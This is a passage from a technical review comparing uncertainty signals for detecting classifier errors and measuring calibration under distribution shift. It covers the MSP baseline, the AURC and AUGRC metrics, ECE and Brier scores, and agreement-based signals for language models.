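Jaeger and colleagues traced the confusion to separate research fields, each testing its own methods on its own task. In 2022 they built FD-Shifts, a benchmark that scores signals from all of these fields on how well they catch a classifier's errors. It uses six image datasets, with test images ranging from ordinary held-out ones to corrupted images, unseen subclasses and new classes. No signal from the literature beat the softmax baselines (MSP, with or without dropout sampling) across this range. One of these baselines was best or close to best everywhere except on new classes.

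The table compares MSP with Mahalanobis on the vision transformer. The scores are AURC multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, ordinary held-out set | 86 | 188 |
| Tissue slides from another clinic | 63 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | 70 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as new classes | 238 | 219 |
| House numbers, unseen digits | 147 | 124 |
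| Wildlife photographs, unseen species | 267 | 360 |

The last three rows test new classes, and Mahalanobis wins only two of them. These tests are also closer to OOD detection than to failure detection, because Jaeger and colleagues left out the classifier's errors on familiar images to focus on the new classes. In practice, a signal has to catch both kinds of error.

The tissue slides are the part of FD-Shifts closest to the hospital's problem, and some signals that did well on slides from familiar clinics did badly on slides from a new one. With the transformer, dropout sampling had an AURC of 0.05 on the familiar clinics, slightly better than MSP's 0.09, but on the new clinic its AURC was 304 and MSP's was 63. With the convolutional network, the AURC of Deep Gamblers, a method that learns when to abstain during training, rose from 4 on the familiar clinics to 218 on the new one, while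 MSP's rose from 10 to 143. Dropout sampling and Deep Gamblers also change the classifier's predictions, so some of the increase in AURC may come from lower accuracy. The convolutional network's scores on these slides also varied a lot between training runs.

Even rounding can reverse a ranking. The transformer's top probabilities on CIFAR-10 are so high that many round to exactly 1 in the usual 32-bit format, which erases their order. In 64-bit format, MSP had an AURC of 0.95 and beat Mahalanobis, which doesn't use the softmax and scored 1.48. In 32-bit format, MSP's AURC rose to 3.48, which put it behind Mahalanobis. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit precision or dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax.

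Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and similarly found that none consistently beat the softmax baseline, even though some took far more computation. Ensembles made the classifier more accurate but were not consistently better at separating its correct outputs from its errors.

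One of the nine, TrustScore, divides the distance to the nearest training example of any other class by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. It did well on some datasets but was clearly worse than the baseline on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in the network's features. In all but one of the datasets, the test data was much like the training data, so the study provides little evidence about shifts. The exception was a set of colon tissue slides whose test images came from different clinical centres.

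### Why the top probability is hard to beat

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, give a theoretical reason for these results. Suppose a system releases n outputs one by one and records the average loss so far after each. The output in position j enters every average from the j-th to the n-th, so its total weight is

wⱼ = 1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n

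The weights fall with j, so ordering the outputs from smallest to largest expected loss minimizes the expected total. When the loss counts errors, an output's expected loss is its probability of being wrong. The model's own estimate of that probability is 1 − MSP, or, for an ensemble, 1 minus the highest averaged probability. If these estimates are right, no other signal can do better than MSP on average.

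The estimates don't need to be accurate, as long as they put the outputs in the right order. A distribution shift can disrupt that order if the model becomes more confident on inputs it gets wrong.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can require a different quantity from detecting errors. Suppose two networks classify slides as A or B. On the first slide, both networks give each class 50%. On the second, one network is certain of A and the other is certain of B. The averaged prediction is 50% for each class on both slides, so MSP is 0.5 and an error is equally likely on both. But the networks disagree only about the second slide, which suggests that their training data did not determine which class is correct. Mutual information measures this disagreement. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is 0 for the first slide and 0.69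 for the second.

Hofman and colleagues found that, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, mutual information detected unfamiliar images better than two other measures of disagreement. With an ensemble and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, its AUROC was 0.860, against 0.852 for a measure based on squared differences and 0.762 for one that considers only disagreement about the top class. The comparison omits MSP, so it doesn't establish that mutual information is the best detector overall. FD-Shifts had found no such advantage on new classes. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and house numbers as the new classes, mutual information had an AURC of 453, worse than the 429 for the average entropy of the individual predictions, which ignores disagreement.

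### When the best OOD detector is the worst failure detector

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compares the two tasks most directly, testing 18 methods on ImageNet. Mahalanobis was the best at telling corrupted images from clean ones and the worst at telling right from wrong predictions on clean images. It had an advantage on the first task because it had been tuned on the same corruptions at the same strength. Its lead disappeared when the corruptions were one step stronger.

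Across all methods and their variants, the correlation between AUROC for OOD detection and AUROC for error detection was −0.25. The exact value means little because most methods were within 0.014 of the plain classifier at error detection. But the correlation was not clearly positive, as it would need to be for a team to choose a failure detector from an OOD ranking.

Mucsányi and colleagues also repeated the whole study on CIFAR-10 with a different network. The rank correlation between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results was below 0.5 on nine of their 13 tasks.

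Shin and Kim recently tested error-detection signals on shifted images whose correct labels are still among the known classes. Their test data were 75 sets of corrupted ImageNet images, a set of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, and a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The table gives the mean AUROC for error detection, in percent, for six signals and three networks.

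| Signal | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.4 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Energy | 77.4 | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| ViM | 70.7 | 77.6 | 75.4 |
| ASH | 65.7 | 75.9 | 57.8 |
| KNN | 49.4 | 52.5 | 68.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.3 | 80.7 | 77.6 |

ASH, which led the ImageNet ranking for OOD detection in *OpenOOD v1.5*, trails MSP by 9 to 25 points here. ViM, one of the steadiest OOD detectors, trails MSP by 8 to 15 points. Mahalanobis is the best of the five OOD detectors on ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4 but falls below chance on ViT-B/16.

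A good OOD detector may also use information that has little to do with the main task. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) trained separate classifiers on the same 8,963 fetal ultrasound images to predict the anatomical plane, the scanner model, the image type and the mother's body-mass group. They combined each task with eight uncertainty methods. With almost every method, the scanner classifiers were best at detecting images from other sites, including some in Africa with simpler scanners. The plane classifiers were much better at detecting images of unfamiliar anatomy from the original collection.

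Wong and colleagues then used all these signals to decide which plane labels to release. The scanner classifiers had done well at OOD detection, but they generally did worse at this task than the plane classifiers. This makes sense, because an image from an unusual scanner may still show the anatomy clearly. Wong and colleagues suggest choosing a method by how well it detects OOD inputs if the system monitors changes in the data, and by how well it abstains if the system refers uncertain cases to clinicians. The hospital's team wants the second kind of system.

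### How the metric can reorder methods

AURC and AUGRC both average errors over every level of coverage, but they count them differently. If R(c) is the selective risk at coverage c, the generalised risk G(c) = c · R(c) is the share of all cases that the system releases and gets wrong. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), which reports both metrics, defines them as

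AURC = ∫₀¹ R(c) dc and AUGRC = ∫₀¹ G(c) dc

R(c) divides the errors by the number of released outputs. At very low coverage, a single error can make up most or all of the released outputs, so AURC depends heavily on a few confident errors. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) propose AUGRC instead and interpret it as the average risk of undetected failures.

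The size of the effect follows from a formula in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025). If a share q of outputs has a lower signal than a given error, that error has a weight of −ln(1 − q) in AURC and q in AUGRC. An error in the middle of the ranking thus has a weight of 0.69 in AURC and 0.5 in AUGRC. For an error that ranks above 99% of outputs, the weights are 4.6 and 0.99.

This can reverse a ranking. In the next table, two hypothetical signals rank the same ten outputs from one model. Three of the outputs are wrong.

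| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors (1 = most trusted) | 1, 9, 10 | 5, 6, 7 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Selective risk at 40% coverage | 25% | 0% |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Signal B scores much better on AURC, because the error at the top of signal A's ranking contributes 0.29 of A's 0.32. Signal A scores better on AUGRC and AUROC. The hospital releases 80% of its slides, so it should choose A, which would let through one error in every eight released slides, compared with three for B. A team that releases only 40% should choose B.

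AUGRC and AUROC agree here because the signals all come from the same model. For a single model with error rate e and a large test set, AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · e(1 − e) + e²/2, so both metrics always rank the signals in the same order. They can disagree when the signals come from different models, because AUGRC also depends on the model's accuracy.

When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC in a comparison of 13 signals, the rankings changed substantially on five of six datasets. FD-Shifts used AURC, so its ordering of closely matched signals may differ under AUGRC. MSP's lead over OOD detectors seems less dependent on the metric. On the three networks in Shin and Kim's table, MSP outperforms all five detectors on both AUGRC and excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same outputs would have.

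Researchers also disagree about whether a signal should get credit for making the classifier more accurate. Jaeger and colleagues think it should. ConfidNet, which trains a small extra network to predict the probability of the true class, had a better AUROC than dropout sampling on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but a worse AURC because dropout sampling also prevented some errors. Bernhardt and colleagues preferred AUROC because an ensemble can have a better AURC without being any better at detecting its own errors.

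The choice of score matters for evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities. In the ImageNet tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, these methods had the best AUROC for detecting errors, but they lost their lead when the score included accuracy because their classifiers made more errors. A team comparing signals for a fixed classifier can ignore accuracy, but a team that can retrain should count all the errors in the predictions it releases.

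### When is MSP a safe default?

MSP is a good default for catching errors when nearly all inputs belong to known classes. The evidence includes results on ordinary held-out data, medical images, corrupted photographs and slides from another clinic. MSP also takes little compute, which matters when signals that need more compute offer little or no improvement.

A model can still make many errors when a method ranks them well. Mucsányi and colleagues found that, for nearly all methods, the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant on increasingly corrupted ImageNet images, while accuracy fell below 25%. If a model is right on only 25 of 100 inputs and a team releases 80 of its outputs, at least 55 of those will be wrong, even if the method ranks every correct output above every wrong one. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy.

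Another weakness of MSP is that it reduces all of a network's features to one number, so an input's features can change in many directions with almost no effect on the score. Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, tries to use some of this lost information. It removes the main directions of variation from the features, then uses what remains to measure the input's distance to training examples of the predicted class. It combines this distance with MSP, using ordinary validation data to set the weight of each.

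CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shifted test set, as measured by excess AURC. SIRC, an older method of this kind, did so in 289, and TrustScore, which doesn't use MSP, did so in 130. The average gains were small, though. On the three networks in the table above, CANARY improved the AUROC by 0.1 to 0.9 points, with the largest gain on EfficientNet-B4, where MSP was weakest.

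Adding a feature-based signal can also make error detection worse. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier and compared MSP, the entropy of the softmax output and the distance to the centre of the predicted class. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.923 for MSP and 0.822 for the distance. A logistic regression that combined all three signals scored 0.881, lower than MSP alone.

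Gogulapati also measured how many outputs each signal could release with a statistical guarantee of at most 5% errors. With 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold, entropy released 84.8% of the test images and the three-signal combination released 80.6%. With 250 labelled images, the combination could not provide the guarantee. This was a single training run with a simple distance measure and no shifted data, but it shows that adding information does not necessarily improve a signal.

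New classes are the main danger for MSP, because the model gets every such input wrong and may still be confident, as the classifier of surgical videos was with unfamiliar instruments. A system that relied on MSP would tend to release these confident errors first.

The more accurate the model, the fewer new-class inputs it takes for MSP to lose its lead. Suppose MSP has an AUROC of 0.92 for errors on familiar inputs and 0.80 for new classes, while a feature-based signal has 0.82 and 0.90. The AUROC for all errors together is the average of the two, weighted by the number of errors of each kind, so the signals tie at 0.86 when half the errors come from new classes. That takes seven new-class inputs for every 100 familiar ones if the classifier is wrong on 7% of familiar inputs, but only one if it is wrong on 1%.

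## Do calibration comparisons survive a change of data or of accuracy?

Calibration comparisons often still hold after a small change in the data, but become unreliable when the change is large or the models differ in accuracy. Calibration matters when a team reads a signal's value as a probability, rather than just using it to decide which outputs to check first. For example, the hospital would be relying on calibration if it released every slide with a confidence above 95% and expected fewer than one in twenty to be wrong.

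### From clean images to corrupted ones

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of calibration under distribution shift. They tested plain softmax probabilities, temperature scaling, dropout sampling, ensembles of ten networks and stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution for each network weight instead of a single value. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax, with T chosen to make the correct labels of a held-out sample most likely. A T above 1 lowers the top probabilities without changing the predicted classes.

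The image tests used 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities, giving 80 corrupted versions each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table shows the quartiles of ECE (lower is better) across those versions. The lower quartile roughly represents mild shifts and the upper quartile severe ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
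|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble ranks behind temperature scaling at the lower quartile but well ahead at the upper one. Temperature scaling corrects for the overconfidence found on familiar data, so it corrects too little when accuracy falls faster than confidence. An ensemble's members tend to disagree more about corrupted images, which lowers the confidence of their averaged prediction. The ensemble's extra parameters don't seem to explain its lead, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium and severe shifts. An ensemble of five networks was enough for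 most of the gain.

The order was different on some other data. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set but the best Brier score under severe shift. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. On a dataset of advertising clicks, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing categories at random, and dropout sampling had a better Brier score than the ensemble once they replaced more than 60% of the categories. Temperature scaling was worse than no correction, with a median ECE of 0.113 against 0.097 for the plain network.

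Later work mostly supports ensembles. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, including new scanners and tissue slides with different staining. Ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, regardless of which correction was used with them. Newer corrections designed for shifts were not clearly better than simple ones.

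The best way to correct calibration depended on whether the model was a single network or an ensemble. For a single network, adding a few unrelated images, such as textures, to the calibration data helped most. For an ensemble, this worsened the trade-off between calibration on familiar data and on shifted data, and calibrating each network before averaging their predictions worked better. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data, so the method that ranks best on a benchmark without shifts may not be the best under shift.

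*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, on satellite and aerial images with simulated disturbances such as cloud. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles were enough to counteract the loss of calibration. The ensemble members shared one frozen encoder, so their predictions may have varied less than those of fully separate networks. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

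By the third grade of severity, the encoders' ranking on clean images was also a poor predictor of their ranking on disturbed ones. On two datasets of colour images, encoders trained on satellite or aerial images had a mean ECE of 0.023 and general-purpose encoders 0.024. At the third grade of cloud, the means rose to 0.44 for the satellite and aerial encoders and 0.25 for the general-purpose ones. A team that treated the clean result as a tie and picked either type could have ended up with a model that was much worse calibrated under cloud.

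Other comparisons of models can be more stable. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) identified the image models that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet, and found that they kept this property on shifted data. Large, recent designs such as vision transformers could stay well calibrated even under severe shifts. However, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, was worse calibrated than a vision transformer on familiar images but had the lowest ECE of all the tested architectures under shift.

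### Prediction intervals and text

A regression model predicts a number and can output an interval to represent its uncertainty. A 90% interval is calibrated if it contains the true value for 90% of inputs. Statisticians call this share coverage, but the term has a different meaning in selective prediction.

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, adjusted each method's intervals until they contained exactly 90% of the true values in a validation set. One task was to count the cells in synthetic microscope images. Without a shift, the intervals of all five basic methods still contained close to 90% of the true values in the test images. When the researchers trained and calibrated on images with 50 to 150 cells and tested on images with 1 to 200, the share fell to about 59% for a Gaussian ensemble,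 whose five networks each predict a mean and a variance.

No basic method reached 90% coverage on any of the six real datasets. On tissue images from another institution, most methods' intervals contained only 55% to 70% of the true values. Conformal prediction also fell short, because its mathematical guarantee of coverage assumes that the calibration and test data are exchangeable. The ensembles still did best on the real datasets when Gustafsson and colleagues considered coverage, interval length and prediction error together. A team could therefore have picked one of the better methods and still had intervals that were far too narrow.

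Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) found a pattern in text similar to the image results in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*. They trained a classifier to separate simple from complex sentences in five languages, then tested it on other sources and on languages missing from its training data. On familiar data, signals from a single softmax output were competitive, and rejecting the 10% least certain sentences raised the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 0.81 to 0.85. Under shift, rejection improved F1 less. Dropout sampling remained comparatively strong, while distance-based signals such as Mahalanobis distance varied widely, and rejecting sentences based on them sometimes lowered F1.

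This comparison under shift measured how much rejecting sentences helped, so it does not show that dropout sampling stayed better calibrated. Dropout sampling also took about 21 seconds per test fold, compared with 1.6 seconds for the softmax signals.

### Why accuracy changes the comparison

A shift usually lowers accuracy, and accuracy affects ECE even if a model's confidence does not change. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence q and is right on a share a of them, with a below q. All its answers fall into one bin, where the mean confidence is q and the accuracy is a. The bin contains every answer, so its weight is 1 and

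ECE = |a − q| = q − a

If two models assign 90% confidence to every answer, and one is right on 80% of questions and the other on 60%, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30. Both have an AUROC of 0.5, because constant confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Likewise, if one model's accuracy drops from 80% to 60% on new data while its confidence stays at 90%, its ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and its AUROC stays at 0.5.

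In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes ordinary comparisons of language models misleading. They compared eight pairs of models or settings on five datasets. Three pairs differed in model size, and five in whether, or how much, the model reasoned before answering. The more accurate model's advantage in ECE tended to grow with the gap in accuracy, with a correlation of −0.67 between the differences in accuracy and ECE.

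Yang and colleagues then repeated each comparison in three ways that control for accuracy:

- *Instance-aligned*: they keep only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered wrongly.
- *Distribution-aligned*: they keep all questions but reweight the more accurate model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy equals the other model's. To bring a model from 80% to 60%, each right answer gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2.
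- *Candidate-aligned*: both models rate the same pool of answers, which contains one answer from each model.

Controlling for accuracy can shrink a large lead in calibration to almost nothing. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 70B was right 79% of the time and the 8B version 60%. The ECE of their stated confidence was 0.189 for the 70B model and 0.299 for the 8B model. After reweighting to control for accuracy, the values were 0.295 and 0.299.

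The three controls can also produce different rankings. On the same questions, Qwen2.5 72B's ordinary ECE was 0.12 lower than the 7B version's. Its ECE was 0.10 lower when both models rated the same answers, but 0.07 higher after reweighting.

The next table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each control changed which method had the lowest ECE. Besides stated confidence and P(True), Yang and colleagues tested self-consistency, which is the share of ten sampled answers that match the first one.

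| Group | No reversal | Instance-aligned only | Distribution-aligned only | Candidate-aligned only | Two or all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 27.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 55.0 |
| P(True) | 30.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Self-consistency | 27.5 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| FreshQA (current facts) | 25.0 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 45.8 | 16.7 |
| TriviaQA | 20.8 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 29.2 |
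| GPQA Diamond (expert science) | 25.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 45.8 |
| LiveBench (reasoning) | 20.8 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 41.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic problems) | 50.0 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 41.7 |

At least one control reversed the order in 86 of the 120 comparisons (72%). However, each comparison had three chances to reverse, and some of the gaps are small. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions, they found only 31 comparisons in which the ordinary gap and a controlled gap were both clearly different from zero and opposite in direction. Reversals were much less common when the models' accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points.

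A reversal under these controls does not necessarily mean the ordinary ranking was wrong. Suppose model C always states 80% and is right 80% of the time, while model D always states 70% and is right 60% of the time. C has an ECE of 0 and D has an ECE of 0.10. Reweighting C to 60% accuracy raises its ECE to 0.20, so D now looks better, although C was perfectly calibrated on the actual questions. The ordinary ECE is the appropriate measure for someone who wants to read the confidence as a probability. The controlled versions suit a researcher who wants to know whether one model assigns confidence better, regardless of accuracy.

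Yang and colleagues rank models rather than uncertainty methods. Their result does not affect a comparison of two signals for the same answers from the same model, such as its stated confidence and P(True), because the accuracy is identical. Temperature scaling also leaves accuracy unchanged. But ensembles, dropout sampling and new training recipes change the predictions, so differences in accuracy can again affect the comparison. In the image tests by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles also had the highest accuracy under shift, which may explain some of their lead in ECE.

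### Bins and scoring rules

The number and placement of the bins can change an ECE ranking without any change in data or accuracy. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. A model makes 450 predictions with a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with a confidence of 0.58, all correct. With ten equal bins, every prediction falls between 0.5 and 0.6. The mean confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy 0.55, so ECE is only 0.003. With 20 bins, the two groups fall into different bins, and ECE becomes 0.45 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.42 = 0.465.

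Nixon and colleagues also applied eight recalibration methods to one CIFAR-10 network and ranked them with 32 versions of calibration error. Temperature scaling came first by standard ECE but fell to fifth when they changed only the bins, from equal widths to equal numbers of predictions. They also varied the number of bins from 10 to 50 and measured how well the rankings agreed. The mean rank correlation was 0.37 for versions with equal-width bins and 0.59 for versions with equal-count bins, which is why they recommend equal-count bins.

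Putting an equal number of predictions in each bin does not solve the problem completely. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) used such bins to measure calibration error and still found that the order of ensemble methods depended on the number of bins. However, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports a stable order of methods with 20 to 50 equal-width bins. Segmentation models label every pixel, which probably gives enough predictions to fill even narrow bins.

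The Brier score needs no bins. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property, and a signal that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones can score perfectly on it. In the following invented example, a model gets seven of ten answers right. One signal is 0.70 for every answer, and the other is 0.95 for right answers and 0.45 for wrong ones. The Brier score here uses only the confidence in the chosen answer.

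| | Constant signal | Separating signal |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.17 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which audits language models that grade other models' answers, uses mainly the Brier score and log loss, with ECE as a secondary measure. Log loss, also a proper scoring rule, is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.

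The choice of metric affects real rankings too. In the ImageNet tests by Ovadia and colleagues, the ensemble had the best median ECE and Brier score of six methods, but dropout sampling had the second-best median ECE and the second-worst median Brier score (0.754, against 0.733 for the plain network).

Proper scoring rules also have weaknesses as a basis for rankings. Ashukha and colleagues averaged an ensemble's predictions over altered copies of each ImageNet image. This worsened the log loss at the default temperature but improved it after they tuned the temperature for each method. They recommend comparing methods only after such tuning, but a team facing an unexpected shift has no labelled data to tune on. After tuning, the correlation between log loss and accuracy was above 0.95 in absolute value, so a ranking of different models by log loss may largely be a ranking by accuracy.

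### Calibration without separation

The constant signal in the table above is perfectly calibrated but gives no reason to check one answer before another. Khallaf and Sharoff's results suggest that calibration can be only loosely related to the separation of right from wrong answers. In each of their five languages, the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC was between −0.17 and 0. A value close to −1 would mean that good calibration goes with good separation, because lower is better for ECE and higher is better for AUROC.

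A team with labelled data can often repair poor calibration. In the example above, it could map 0.95 to 1 and 0.45 to 0, which would give the separating signal an ECE of 0. No mapping can make the constant signal separate right answers from wrong ones, because it gives both the same value. So for gating and escalation, a team should generally choose a signal that separates well and then calibrate it.

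However, the repair may not hold when the data shift, which matters if the team uses a fixed confidence threshold. Under the heaviest cloud in the tests by Lehmann and colleagues, mean accuracy fell to 15%, but the models were still confident enough to answer almost every input. A rule that always sends the least confident fifth of inputs to a person would still get those inputs reviewed, but it would catch more errors than random checks only if confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones.

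## Are the rankings steadier for language models and agents?

Rankings are not clearly steadier for language models and agents than for image classifiers. Signals that measure agreement between repeated answers lead in many comparisons, but changing the model can reverse the order even when the questions stay the same. For agents, which carry out a task in many steps, the order can also depend on how a signal combines information from those steps.

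### What is different about text

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so a benchmark can check its output against a label. A language model writes its answer freely, so someone has to decide whether "the French capital" matches the reference answer "Paris". Unit tests can check code, and comparing the final number is enough for school mathematics. For most other text, researchers count the words an answer shares with the reference or ask another language model to judge. Any mistakes the judge makes affect the scores of the signals being compared.

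The signals are different too. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability. The sequence probability of an answer y with L tokens is their product:

SP(y) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_L

A length-normalised version takes the L-th root, which gives a typical probability per token. Neither version needs an extra call to the model if the provider discloses the probabilities. Agreement signals, such as semantic entropy, require several answers to the same question, so they multiply the computation and vary a little between sets of samples. Self-assessment signals, such as P(True) and stated confidence, usually need one extra call.

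### Question answering, mathematics and code

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest of the recent comparisons in *The Origins of Stochasticity*. They tested 21 methods on TriviaQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems). For answers without written reasoning, they averaged the ranks of 16 methods over seven metrics and four small models. Two agreement signals, Deg and EigV, had the best average ranks. Deg measures how similar the sampled answers are to one another, and EigV uses those similarities to estimate how many different meanings the answers contain.

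The table shows the AUROC of Deg in percent, with the best signal for each setting in brackets. NumSet counts the distinct meanings among the samples, and BSDetector combines both agreement among the samples and the model's assessment of its own answer.

| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.9 (BSDetector, 72.3) | 45.7 (stated confidence, 54.7) | 54.6 (P(True), 70.3) |
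| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 (P(True), 85.8) | 51.8 (P(True), 64.0) | 48.3 (BSDetector, 75.7) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.4 (EigV, 81.5) | 61.7 (NumSet, 63.0) | 60.6 (Deg is best) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.6 (EigV, 83.6) | 67.1 (NumSet, 68.0) | 61.4 (Deg is best) |

Choosing Deg would give a regret of at most 1.3 points on any task with the Llama models, but 2 to 27 points with the Qwen models. The best signal for Llama always uses agreement alone, while for Qwen it always includes the model's assessment of its own answer. Ou and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models are better at judging their own output.

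The HumanEval scores are each uncertain by 4 to 5 points, so some of those gaps may be partly due to chance. The TriviaQA scores are uncertain by less than one point. On TriviaQA, P(True) beats Deg by 10 points with Qwen3-4B but trails it by 35 points with Llama-3.2-3B, where it scores 48.7, slightly worse than guessing.

Agreement signals did not always do well with large models either. On DeepSeek-V3, which is much bigger than the other four models, Deg scored 57.3 on TriviaQA and 41.5 on HumanEval. BSDetector beat it by 12 points on GSM8K.

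Another weakness of the average ranks is that the signals don't all seem to have been scored on the same answers. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, sequence probability and stated confidence have similar AUROCs of 61.0 and 59.3, but their AURCs are 93.8% and 68.9%. Such a gap is possible only if the answers differed in accuracy, perhaps because asking for a confidence also changes the answer. Most of the seven metrics depend on accuracy, so a signal can rank higher just because its answers were more accurate.

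The ranking changed again when Qwen3-1.7B wrote out its reasoning before answering. Deg's AUROC rose from 69.9 to 84.4 on TriviaQA and from 45.7 to 88.4 on GSM8K. P(True) fell slightly on TriviaQA, to 63.5, and lost its large lead over Deg on HumanEval. The GSM8K result is uncertain because reasoning also raised accuracy from around 2% to 70%, and an AUROC based on 2% correct answers is very imprecise. Five signals designed specifically for reasoning had AUROCs of only 44 to 57 on TriviaQA and GSM8K.

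Signals trained on labelled examples have the same difficulty with new data. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) trained small classifiers to recognise false statements from a model's internal activations. They beat earlier classifiers of this kind on average, but did not generalise well from one benchmark to another. Training on two benchmarks in succession reduced the drop in performance in some cases.

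### Grading and recommendation

Many language models are used to choose from a short list instead of answering freely. In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied one such use, grading students' answers. They compared 14 signals across 14 models, 14 exam questions and three prompt styles, sampling five grades per answer.

Four of the signals use only the grades: the entropy of the five grades, the share that differ from the most common grade, the gap between the two most common grades, and the number of distinct grades. The other ten compare the explanations that come with the grades. The four grade-only signals had the best average ranks by AUROC, from 4.7 for entropy to 5.9 for the number of distinct grades. The others averaged between 7.0 and 10.0, and a version of semantic entropy came last. Clustering long explanations by meaning probably adds noise when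 the grade itself already shows whether two outputs agree.

This pattern is fairly stable for families, but less so for individual signals. Entropy's average rank of 4.7 out of 14 means that it was often not the best, and the next signal was only 0.1 behind, at 4.8. Five grades on a four-point scale can split in only six ways (5, 4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1 and 2+1+1+1), so the four simple signals can't differ much.

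The ranks changed least with the style of prompt, more with the model and most with the exam question. The order of the families could also reverse between models. On two public datasets, Li and colleagues found that the simple signals did better with the weakest grader, StableLM 2 1.6B, while the signals that compare explanations did better with the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash. They attribute this to Gemini's more coherent explanations and recommend switching families once a model grades accurately enough. Two models are little evidence for such a rule, but the result suggests that a signal chosen with a weak model may not be the best choice for a strong one.

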